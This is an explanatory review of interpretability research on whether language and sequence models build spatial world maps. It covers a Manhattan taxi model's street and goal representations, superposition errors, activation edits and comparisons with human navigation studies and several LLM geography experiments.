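A taxi can make only legal turns and still never reach its destination. To find out how the model chooses among legal turns, the researchers sorted positions on training rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination and averaged the activations in each group. They used the averages to construct a plane in the activation space where the angle corresponds to the bearing. On held-out rides, this "goal compass" gave the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees.

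When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18 degrees after up to 12 moves. When they deleted the plane from the activations, the model reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 percent of the time, down from 94 percent, although more than 99 percent of its moves remained legal. Deleting a random plane made almost no difference. A trip can therefore fail because the model has lost the direction of its destination, even if it represents the streets and the taxi's position correctly.

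### How the taxi gets lost

The model has about 4,500 intersection features but only 1,600 dimensions, and 90 percent of the variation among the features lies in 244 of those dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, so when the model activates one intersection's feature, the nearest other feature also appears active, at about two-thirds the strength.

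The overlap does no harm as long as the true intersection's feature is the strongest. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, and the angle between its feature and a wrong one is θ. The overlap gives the wrong feature a strength of *s* cos θ. To become the strongest, it needs an extra boost from other activity in the same dimensions, and the boost must exceed

*s* × (1 − cos θ)

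The table gives this margin for a strong and a weak signal. The two strengths are round numbers close to those Beckmann and colleagues measured. The other figures are medians for three kinds of error they identified.

| Overlap with the true intersection (cos θ) | Legal moves in common | Margin when *s* = 500 | Margin when *s* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | All | 175 | 88 |
| 0.38 | A third | 310 | 155 |
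| 0.08 | None | 460 | 230 |

When the signal is strong, interference can usually make a wrong intersection the strongest only if its feature overlaps closely with the true one's. In this model, such intersections tend to have the same exits, so the next move is legal at both. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a place permits. The recent positions then usually correct the error. On trips to distant destinations, a wrong intersection was strongest at 1.5 percent of steps, and the model recovered from 68 percent of these errors within five moves.

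When the signal is weak, the interference can promote an intersection with different exits. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is. Most of the impossible turns occur after 60 or more moves with the destination still far away, when the signal is especially weak.

The destination itself affects the signal. When the researchers took 800 partly completed rides and changed only the destination, from nearby to far away, the signal weakened in 86.5 percent of them. They suspect the model learned this adjustment in training, but they don't know what it is for. Changing the destination also makes the turns already taken less likely, which may weaken the signal.

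Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 impossible turns by the model's state just before each one. They then removed the interference, left the signal for the true intersection unchanged, and measured how much the probability of impossible moves fell.

| State of the model just before the impossible turn | Share of turns | Probability removed by clearing the interference |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one is strongest | 25% | 80% |
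| The true intersection is strongest, but others still promote impossible moves | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A feature that promotes stopping is active, with strong interference | 16% | 74% |

Nearly all the remaining turns were very improbable moves picked by random sampling. The researchers could also cause the error deliberately. In 400 states where the model was working normally, they added the feature of a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the model preferred an impossible move 48 percent of the time, and all of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. Adding random directions of the same strength had this effect in at most 12 percent of cases.

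The same explanation applies to the compression test. The activations correctly indicated the shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. This confirms that the model made its errors later, on the continuations.

In the detour test, a single forced turn didn't noticeably weaken the signal. But adversarial detours usually lead away from the destination. After 60 moves, the taxi was typically still about 30 moves from its goal, on a route quite unlike those in the training data. About half of the impossible turns in this test happened when an unrelated intersection had the strongest signal.

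### Telling the model where the taxi is

If poor localisation causes the failures, giving the model the right position should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by tracking each taxi on the real map and adding the correct intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to distant destinations that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
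| Trips completed despite adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

Besides locating the taxi, adding an intersection's feature promotes the legal moves there, so the edit would make those moves more likely even if the model had never lost its position. But those moves come from the model's own average for that intersection, so the edit would also have promoted any false streets the model had learned there. The improvement on distant trips is therefore good evidence that the stored exits are right.

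The repair is much less complete on the other two tests, where about three-quarters of the detour failures and two-thirds of the compression failures remained. Some detour failures have nothing to do with streets, since the model ended about 11 percent of the detour trips at the wrong place without making an impossible turn. The edit also strengthens the true signal without clearing the interference, and the table of failures suggests that clearing it would help. Even allowing for this, the repair test alone wouldn't justify attributing most failures to localisation. Beckmann and colleagues do so because of what they saw just before the impossible turns.

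The problem may arise partly because the model imitates the random walks it was trained on. These walks meander, and the model takes 3.7 times as many moves as necessary when it completes trips to destinations 10 to 25 moves away. The researchers found a single direction that controls this meandering. Subtracting it cut the ratio to 1.3, but also reduced the share of trips that ended at the destination from 95 to 89 percent. Shorter trips would rarely last 60 moves, so this edit might also prevent many impossible turns, but the researchers don't report whether it does. They also suggest training the model on long, distant trips.

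### Why the two papers report different failure rates

The two groups tested the same random-walk model and published different scores.

| Test | Vafa and colleagues | Beckmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trips to distant destinations | About 80% valid | 81% reach the destination, 91.5% make no impossible turn |
| Adversarial detours at 75% of turns | 51% | 63.1% |
| Compression score | 0.50 | 0.524 |

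The figures in the first row don't really conflict, because Vafa and colleagues counted a trip as invalid if anything went wrong, while the 91.5 percent figure is based only on impossible turns. The compression scores are within the margin of error.

The detour scores are harder to reconcile. The first score has a standard error of 5 points and the second about 1.5, so a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Beckmann and colleagues used the original code for their score, and a separate run of 10,000 trips gave 63.6 percent. The higher score is therefore the better estimate, though it isn't clear why the first was so low.

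### What kind of map is it?

The evidence so far is for a graph map, but the model may also have a metric one. A linear formula fitted on four-fifths of the intersections predicts the latitude and longitude of the rest from their features, with an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates. The typical error is about 11 percent of the coordinates' spread.

This score needs the same caution as the probes on world cities. The researchers chose the held-out intersections at random, so nearly all of them have close neighbours among the intersections used to fit the formula. The same method also gave an R² of 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in an untrained network. This is probably because the training rides are random walks, which tend to end near their start, so rides through any intersection mostly have origins and destinations in the same area. Even an untrained network mixes the names of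 those origins and destinations into its activations, and averaging over many rides then gives neighbouring intersections similar activations. The formula can therefore recover about half of the variation in the coordinates before training, and training accounts for most of the rest.

Location also has little influence on the overall arrangement of the features. Beckmann and colleagues divided the features into 104 clusters and compared these with groupings of the intersections by legal moves and by location. The adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the features of the closest pairs had an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the most distant pairs. Representational similarity analysis would therefore find only a weak trace of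 geography, even though coordinates can be read from the model almost perfectly.

No experiment has shown that the model uses the coordinates. The teleportation edits replaced an intersection's whole feature, including its legal moves, so they don't isolate location. The goal compass is better evidence of metric information, because the model depends on the bearing of a place 30 moves away, which a list of connections doesn't directly give. But the model could have learned which way to head between pairs of neighbourhoods without computing the bearing from coordinates. Researchers could test this by changing only the part of an intersection's feature that encodes latitude and longitude. If the model computes bearings from coordinates, the compass should turn by a predictable angle.

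### The models trained on shortest paths

The defence of the random-walk model doesn't extend to the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to all three.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
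| Next intersection predicted by fitted formulas | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both shortest-path models represent compass directions but show little sign of an accurate street map. Their scores of around 20 percent are poor, since always guessing the most common set of exits would be right for 9.6 percent of intersections. The original diagnosis of an incoherent map may well be correct for these models. The noisy model is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more training data (8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion, counting repeats), so the type of route seems to matter more than model size or the amount of training data.

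However, low scores on these measures could also mean that the model stores positions in a form that averages don't capture. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a linear probe identified the current intersection 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for difference-in-means features. But position edits based on the probe's directions worked in only 20.5 percent of scenes, compared with 35.5 percent for edits based on difference-in-means. The probe could usually read the position, but neither method found a form of it that reliably controls the model's next move.

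In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a smaller experiment. They trained transformers on grids of 16 named places. Every training example used new names, so the model had to work out the layout from the walk in its prompt instead of learning one fixed city. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to read a walk around the grid and then give the shortest path between two places.

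To find out how each model keeps track of position, the researchers erased the activations of all past direction words at one layer after another. The random-walk model failed to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves when they did this in the early layers. From layer 8 onwards, the erasure made no difference because the model had already converted the directions into a position. The shortest-path models on the grids depended on the direction words in all 12 layers. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model behaved more like the random-walk model, since its current position was still 99 percent readable after they removed the features of past moves.

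In the random-walk model's middle layers, the activations formed a grid from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. In the last layers, places with the same legal moves clustered together, as they do in the taxi model. This suggests that grouping by legal moves isn't specific to Manhattan. It may develop because the last layers have to predict the next move, which depends more on which moves are legal than on the location.

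Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of routes in the training data, but their models also had different tasks. The shortest-path models were scored only on the final route, not on the walk that preceded it. Further training with random walks in the prompts made one of these models better on unfamiliar grids, but the model still relied on the direction words in every layer. It was still learning shortest paths, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it had to predict the random walks.

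### Training a model to predict its next activation

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarise the route so far in a single activation. Teoh and colleagues addressed this with next-latent prediction. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's current final-layer activation and the next move, and has to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation. The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

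total loss = error in the next token + λ₁ × error in the predicted activation + λ₂ × error in the token probabilities computed from it

The λs are weights that the researchers choose. For Manhattan, they applied the second network repeatedly to predict up to eight moves ahead. The second network can predict well only if the current activation contains everything relevant about the route, so the transformer learns to put that information there. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

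Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each activation contains all the information about the past that is useful for predicting the future. This is weaker than coherence, because the model could still keep irrelevant details of the route, and two routes to the same intersection could then produce different activations. Experiments are needed to show whether the model discards those details in practice.

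The next table compares two models of the same size, both trained on six passes through the random walks. The first three rows are Teoh and colleagues' results, and the others are from Beckmann and colleagues' tests of the same models.

| Measure | Next token only | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed despite random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Compression score, Teoh and colleagues' test | 0.65 | 0.71 |
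| Effective number of dimensions used | 160 | 53 |
| Trips completed despite adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score, original test | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Next intersection predicted by fitted formulas | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps at which a wrong intersection is strongest | 0.56% | 0.24% |

Next-latent prediction has a smaller advantage in navigation in Beckmann and colleagues' tests. The advantage falls from 10 points to 1 on detours, which were adversarial instead of random, and from 0.06 to 0.03 on compression. It is clearer inside the model, where the method improved the reading of streets by 13 points and cut the slips by more than half. This fits the training method, since a model must represent where a turn leads to predict its activation after the turn.

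Other kinds of look-ahead training may achieve much of this. A model that Teoh and colleagues trained to predict several future moves, but not activations, also completed 95 percent of trips with random detours and used about 58 dimensions. Its compression score was 0.64, no better than with ordinary training.

If the superposition account is right and overlap between features causes the slips, models with more tightly packed features should also slip more. The three random-walk models show the reverse. The average angle to the nearest feature is 48 degrees in the original model, which has a slip rate of 1.52 percent. It is 47 degrees in the smaller model, which slips 0.56 percent of the time, and 42 degrees in the one with next-latent prediction, which slips 0.24 percent of the time. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the other two, both smaller, trained for much longer than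 the original. Beckmann and colleagues' edits still show that interference causes errors within the original model. But the strength and reliability of the position signal seem to explain the differences between models better than crowding does.

### Can activations settle the dispute?

Vafa's group doesn't appear to have published a reply. The closest statement of its position came a year earlier, in Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* argued that a model's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data, and that when a probe can read several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, the probe can't show which one the model uses.

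The position edits largely answer the second objection, because they change the model's next move in the way the street map predicts. The first objection still has force, because the taxi model does worst on trips unlike those in its training data, and its accurate map doesn't prevent this. The 2024 paper's standard concerns only outputs, so the random-walk model fails it regardless of what its activations contain. That failure matters to anyone relying on the model for directions, but someone trying to repair it would need to know that the streets in its map are mostly right.

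The 2025 paper also proposed a test that goes beyond examining routes and activations. The researchers gave a trained model small, artificial tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state, such as predicting a 0 or 1 randomly assigned to each Othello position. After further training on a few examples, a model that organises its knowledge by board position should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. The Othello models tended instead to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves.

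Vafa and colleagues regard this tendency as a sign that a model has learned something other than the underlying world. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi model but consider it compatible with a good map, since the model also distinguishes almost every intersection. In a training run they followed, the grouping appeared before the model could reliably tell intersections apart. After 3,000 steps, the model's features gave the right exits for 98 percent of intersections, but only 22 percent of intersections were identifiable on at least 90 percent of visits. By the end of training, 99.6 percent were identifiable that often, and most of the grouping remained.

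Researchers could test how much the grouping matters by adapting the 2025 test to Manhattan. They could give every intersection a random label, train the random-walk model further on a few labelled routes, and ask it for the labels at the ends of new routes. If the model generalises from its map, it should give the same label for two routes to the same intersection. If it generalises from legal moves, it should also apply a label learned at one intersection to distant ones with the same exits.

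## Is spatial knowledge stored as one map or as separate links?

The taxi model trained on random walks contains an accurate street map, but researchers found mostly a network linking each intersection to its neighbours. A general language model might similarly store "Lyon is 390 km from Paris" and "Lyon is north of Marseille" as separate facts, and combine such facts when a question requires it. Or it might store one layout with a position for every place, and use that to answer every question about distance or direction.

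A model can't store the distance between every pair of places. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 places, so a map of them needs 79,170 coordinates, while a full table of distances needs about 783 million entries. Llama-2-7B has only about seven billion parameters for everything it has learned. A model that relies on links must therefore store a small share of the distances and work out the rest, so the two hypotheses lead to different predictions.

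| Test | One layout | Separate links |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about two places that no text compares | About as accurate as for other pairs | Less accurate as the chain of links gets longer |
| Change the stored location of one place | All its distances and directions change together | Only answers that use the changed link change |
| Compare errors across kinds of question | The same distortions appear | The distortions can differ |
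| Reach one answer in two ways | The answers agree, apart from random error | The answers can conflict |

A model could also use both methods. Baumgartner and colleagues found that their model trained on random walks used a simpler rule for short walks and its internal coordinates for longer ones.

### People in an impossible maze

Psychologists disagree about whether people store spatial knowledge as one map or as separate links. The maze with invisible wormholes that Baumann and Mallot reanalysed comes from *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017). Twenty people learned that maze, and 19 learned an ordinary version of it. The researchers compared three hypotheses about what people learn: a metric map, a plain graph of connections, or a labelled graph, which adds local distances and angles to the connections.

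Participants needed about as many attempts per object to learn an impossible maze with wormholes (1.8) as an ordinary one (1.6), though the impossible maze should be harder to learn if people build a metric map. People took the short route through a wormhole in 84 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the corresponding route in the ordinary maze. A plain graph would not explain this preference for shorter paths.

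During training, everyone walked directly from a home base to each object, which gave them enough information to work out the objects' true positions. The walls then disappeared, and participants had to walk straight from one object to another. Those who had learned the wormhole maze set off 37 degrees away from the true direction on average, compared with 4 degrees for the others. A labelled graph that includes the wormholes predicts an error of 45 degrees.

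The directions there and back also conflicted. They would be exactly opposite on a flat map, but they were off by 75 degrees in the wormhole group, compared with 9 degrees in the control group. In a second experiment with 11 people, an object's remembered direction jumped past its neighbour's in 66 percent of cases, reversing their order.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people remember a graph of local distances and angles, and add these up along a path when they need a shortcut. They reject a distorted map because it would put each object in a single place, whereas participants walked correctly from home to an object but missed the same object when they started elsewhere. However, the walks from home followed visible corridors, where people didn't need an accurate direction, which weakens this argument. Baumann and Mallot's distorted flat map also predicted the headings about as well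 as the graph did.

Finding routes requires less than either kind of metric knowledge. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people could usually take the shortest route through impossible mazes, although people in an earlier study had made gross errors when pointing to places in them. Whether a turn had previously led to a target affected people's choices at junctions in these mazes more than it would have if they had always taken the shortest route. A language model that gives good routes could likewise be relying on remembered turns.

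### Learning a layout from pairs of places

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* describes a test of whether a language model can turn facts about pairs of places into a layout. The researchers scattered 1,024 places over an imaginary city 100 km wide, with a road every kilometre. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and bearing from one place to another. The places had invented names, so text about real cities couldn't help.

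With 80 percent of the pairs in training, the average error on unseen pairs was 0.11 percent for distance and 0.79 percent for bearing. With 40 percent, the errors were 2.63 percent for distance and 5.36 percent for bearing. The answers from the 80 percent training set must nearly fit a single map, because they closely match the distances and bearings on the real one.

The training facts were "local" only in that each concerned two places, which could be at opposite ends of the city. If the split covered all 523,776 pairs, the 80 percent version gave each place's distance and bearing to about 800 others, and the 40 percent version to about 400. One distance and bearing from a known point is enough to locate a place. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model learns when text relates each place to only a few neighbours.

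The activations suggest that the model stored positions and didn't just combine facts about pairs of places. A nonlinear probe predicted a place's coordinates with an average error of 1.2 km, even for places the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The probe used activations from when the model had read only that place's name, so the model had no second place to compare it with. Distances between activations also correlated strongly with distances in the city.

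The researchers next trained the model on shortest routes to see whether it would use this layout for a different task. They held out 200 places and asked for routes between them. Each answer's roads and distances imply a starting point and an endpoint, which the table compares with the correct ones.

| What the route training or earlier training covered for the 200 places | Exact shortest route | Average error at the start | Average error at the end |
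|---|---|---|---|
| Routes between them and the other 824 places | 83.6% | 0.06 km | 0.48 km |
| Only distances and bearings | 0% | 5.3 km | 10.2 km |
| Nothing | 0% | 49.3 km | 49.8 km |

Random points in the city would give errors of about 50 km. Knowing the distances and bearings therefore helped a great deal with routes, which supports a shared layout. But the layout implied by the routes was much less precise than the one the probe found. A score of 0 percent exaggerates the failure, because with roads 1 km apart, a slightly misplaced start puts the whole route on the wrong street. The route training may also have made the earlier knowledge less precise, since the probe's error had risen to 3.5 km in a version of the model that had routes to the held-out places.

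The model generalised less well when the researchers altered a route. They took 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly, replaced the road in one step with another, and had the model continue. Its next road was valid only 12 percent of the time, and it finished an average of 27 km from the destination. It recovered better at places where the training routes often turned. The researchers conclude that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented. However, shortest routes contain no examples of recovery from a wrong turn, a gap that also affected two of the Manhattan taxi models. The model might therefore know more streets than it can use after a detour.

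*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a related experiment with real geography. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between five places, identified only by codes, and known cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city a code stood for, the models were right 56 percent of the time on average. No training sentence contained the answer, so the models must have connected the new distances with geography they had already learned. Their answers were worse for known cities within 2,000 km of the coded place, which the researchers attribute to trouble giving distances outside the range in the training examples. An accurate layout would supply those distances too, so a model's wrong answers can come from how it learned to answer rather than from what it has stored.

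Whether a model forms one layout may depend on how many tasks it learns. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities. Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently. Training on several tasks made the arrangements more similar, even between models that had no task in common. Ordinary text involves many spatial tasks, so this result is some evidence that general language models form a common layout.

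But when Park added new cities to a model that had already learned all seven tasks, some tasks, which he calls divergent, kept the new cities from fitting into the existing arrangement and made the model generalise worse. A model could therefore have one layout for the places in its original training and separate facts for places it learned about later.

Networks may form a geometry even when storing separate links would be enough. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts a lookup table of links with a "geometric" memory, in which points a few steps apart are also close inside the model. It tested a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, on graphs made of several long paths that start from one centre. In both networks, the vectors for the first and last points of the same path were closer to each other than to those of other paths.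 A table of links would not explain this, since the two points are many steps apart. But the closeness reflects which points are connected, so it doesn't imply that the network stores distances or angles.

### Links combined when a question arrives

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides the best evidence for separate links, but its tasks did not involve geography. The tasks covered family trees, orderings such as who is older, interactions that promote or inhibit something, and equivalence relations. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, and the model had to infer a third. The study tested 11 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Those above roughly ten billion could usually make the inference, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

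Qin and colleagues recombined activations from different prompts to find out how the models stored the relationships, a method they call a mosaic experiment. Suppose that in one prompt, Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In a second prompt, Alice's mother is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. The statement about Carol is the same in both prompts, but it follows a different statement about Alice in each.

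The researchers then copied the activations for the statement about Carol from the second prompt into the first. If the model gives Carol a position in the whole family as it reads, the copied activations should represent her as a sister. If the model stores only the link between Beth and Carol, it should combine that link with the first prompt's statement about Alice and Beth, and answer that Carol is a granddaughter.

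For each kind of relationship, the models mostly gave the answer that separate links predict. There were exceptions, especially in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the transplanted position and a few matched it closely. The researchers also found traces of the earlier statement in the activations for the later one. The models therefore seem to combine links mainly after they read the question, but sometimes partly combine them beforehand.

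In another experiment, Qin and colleagues got a model to give contradictory answers about a family. Transformers look up earlier information through pairs of vectors called keys, which determine what gets looked up, and values, which supply the content. The researchers edited a few of the values that supply Alice's name. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. The two answers must therefore depend on partly different stored information. The edit changed a name and left the links in place, so contradictory answers do not always mean that the underlying structure is contradictory.

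The experiment could be adapted to geography. One prompt could put town B north of town A and town C east of B, and another could put B south of A but keep the statement about C. After the same transplant, a model that stores positions should place C southeast of A, while one that stores links should place it northeast. With only three towns, though, coordinates offer a model little advantage, so a fairer test would use dozens of towns and several questions about each.

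### Different features for different tasks

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a spatial representation that several tasks share. It tested Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters, in English, Chinese and Arabic. One task gave relations between objects, such as "A is left of B", and asked how two objects that hadn't been compared directly were related. Another asked for the direction a person faces after several turns, and a third for the coordinates reached after a series of moves. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

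An and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Only 12 to 18 percent of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. They conclude that the models' spatial representations are fragmented.

That conclusion goes further than the overlap justifies. Heading and position are different quantities, and even a person who uses one map for both would need a separate sense of direction. The researchers also trained the autoencoders on the layer where each task's probe did best, and a feature can look different from one layer to another. Finally, the overlap they found is several times what chance would produce. Spatial features made up 3 to 5 percent of the total, so if each task had a random sample from one common set, about 3 to 5 percent of its features would also appear in another task's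 sample.

The probes recovered only part of the spatial information. In the English tests of Qwen's instruction-trained version, R² was 0.37 for relative position, 0.40 for coordinates and about zero for heading. The model uses some of the information they recovered. In the coordinate task, replacing mid-layer activations with those for a different position moved the answers towards that position.

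The evidence on heading is weaker. Deleting the most important features reduced accuracy on that task by 29 percent, but before the deletion the model was right only 28 percent of the time in English, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four directions. The deletion may only have disrupted its ability to choose an answer. Llama was right less than 5 percent of the time on every task, worse than guessing, although its probe scores were similar to Qwen's. It probably gave answers in the wrong format, so its accuracy is weak evidence about its spatial knowledge.

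### Walking a route backwards

*TurnBack* tests whether language models can reverse walking directions. It uses 36,000 routes, each between 500 and 2,500 metres long, in 12 cities including Toronto and Cape Town. Each model received the directions for a route, along with coordinates and nearby landmarks, and had to write directions back to the start. A program then followed these directions on a street map and counted them as a success if they ended within 20 metres of the route's starting point.

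All 11 models, which date from early 2025 or before, did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best success rates on the easy and medium routes, at 14.5 and 7.6 percent, and no model got back on even 1 percent of the hard ones. The models often gave quite different answers to repeats of the same question. GPT-4o also misjudged the direction from a route's start to its end for 32 percent of a sample of easy routes and 85 percent of hard ones.

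However, reversing a route does not require a map of the city. Suppose the directions are to go north for 300 metres, turn right and go east for 200, then turn left and go north for 100. To get back, a walker goes south for 100 metres, turns right and goes west for 200, then turns left and goes south for 300. A simple procedure produces the return directions by reversing the order of the stretches and turns, replacing each compass direction with its opposite, and swapping left and right.

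The researchers describe a tempting but incorrect version of this procedure, which flips the words within each instruction but leaves each turn attached to the same stretch. In the example, "turn right and go east" becomes "turn left and go west", but a walker heading south has to turn right to go west. Such errors show that a model has failed to keep track of its heading. Neither these errors nor a correct answer would show whether the model knows the streets of Munich, since the procedure works equally well in an invented city.

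GPT-4o's success rate on 200 easy routes in Toronto rose from 6.4 to 43.7 percent when the prompt included a street map. The program that follows the directions must therefore work on at least that share of the routes. The gain also suggests that GPT-4o could not retrieve an equally useful map from memory, although the picture may also have made it easier to keep track of turns.

### The same place or the same moves?

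The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues, which tested Othello models with random labels, also included a simple spatial world. It has five positions in a row, and a walker can step left, step right or stay put. The three middle positions allow all three moves, while each end allows only two. The researchers trained models to predict the walker's moves, then ran the random-label test with 100 sets of labels, training the models further on 100 examples for each set.

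On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label after walks that end in the same place, compared with 0.27 for an untrained one. It scored 0.71 for telling apart positions with different legal moves and 0.63 for telling apart positions with the same legal moves. On the same two measures, the scores for Othello were 0.63 and 0.46. The models therefore group positions by legal moves only partially, since they also retain other differences between positions.

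Other results are more favourable to the models. Vafa and colleagues gave the Othello models new tasks with ordinary rules, such as deciding which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer already trained to predict moves answered that question correctly 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an untrained one. On the random labels, however, the earlier training had not made it more consistent about identical boards (0.70 compared with 0.71). A model can therefore contain much reusable information about the board without treating each board as a single unit.

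The paper's clearest case of fragmentation is a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. A model that makes good spatial predictions could likewise use different rules in different regions, though nobody has run this test on geography.

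### From prompts and artificial worlds to real geography

Most of the evidence for separate links comes from facts given in a prompt, which a model may store differently from facts it learned in training. The model reads a prompt once, and its weights don't change. During training, it may read thousands of sentences about Lyon, and each one adjusts weights that it also uses for other places. There are therefore many more opportunities during training for a compact layout to replace separate facts.

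Qin and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference. They describe earlier evidence that models express facts from training by adding attributes to the activation for a name, so that an activation for "Lyon" might contain "in France". They tested whether relationships in a prompt work the same way and found that they do not. When they replaced Beth's activation with Eve's, taken from another prompt in which Eve was Daisy's daughter, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter, so the information about Daisy had not moved with the name. By contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark could read a city's coordinates from its name without any geographic facts in the prompt.

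Artificial worlds do involve learning in training, but they may make a layout unusually easy to learn. The imaginary city came with exact measurements and hundreds of links per place. Real text describes Paris often and most villages rarely, and it mixes straight-line distances with driving times. A small model trained only on such a city also lacks other sources of information, such as remembered coordinates or country labels, that could help it answer some kinds of questions but not others.

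For well-known places, one approximate layout therefore seems more likely than many separate links, mainly because a place's coordinates can be recovered from its name and *Connecting the Dots* found that models can identify a city from distances. Neither result shows that a model uses the same layout for every answer. The case for a single layout is weaker for obscure places, where a model might know only which country or county a village is in and which town is nearby.

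### Could links pass every coherence test?

A model that stores separate links could give perfectly coherent answers. Suppose each link records the exact distance and direction between two places, the region is small enough to treat as flat, and the model adds the links without error. Every chain of links between the same two places will then give the same distance and direction. The answers will be identical to those from a metric map, so no test of distances, directions or loops could distinguish the two.

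Even wrong links can produce coherent answers if they form no loops. If 999 links join 1,000 towns like the branches of a tree, only one chain connects any two towns, so no other chain can contradict it. One could draw the implied map by starting at any town and adding the links one at a time. Every triangle on that map would close, even if the map were badly distorted.

If there are more links than this, they can contradict each other. With 5,000 links among the 1,000 towns, there are 4,001 independent loops, and an error in any link can keep a loop from closing. The answer may then depend on which chain of links the model uses. The same problem arises if the model stores the link from A to B separately from the link from B to A, as with Beth and Daisy. A model with imperfect links would probably fail a large enough loop test unless it had somehow adjusted the links to agree, which would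 amount to building a layout.

The size of the errors could help distinguish the hypotheses when coherence tests can't. If each link adds an independent error of 20 km in each direction, the error after nine links is 20 × √9, or 60 km. If a layout misplaces every town independently by 20 km in each direction, the error between any two towns is 20 × √2, or about 28 km, however far apart they are. Real layouts may shift whole regions together, so their errors could also grow with distance. Researchers would therefore need to compare pairs of towns that are equally far apart but connected by different numbers of links.

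Researchers could test whether a language model stores spatial knowledge as one map by training it on facts about invented towns, each described only in relation to one or two neighbours. They would then ask it for distances between towns at opposite ends of these chains, without letting it reason in writing. As a second test, they could add a fact that moves one town. If the model stores the towns as one map, its answers for that town's distances to all the others should change, including those the new fact doesn't mention.
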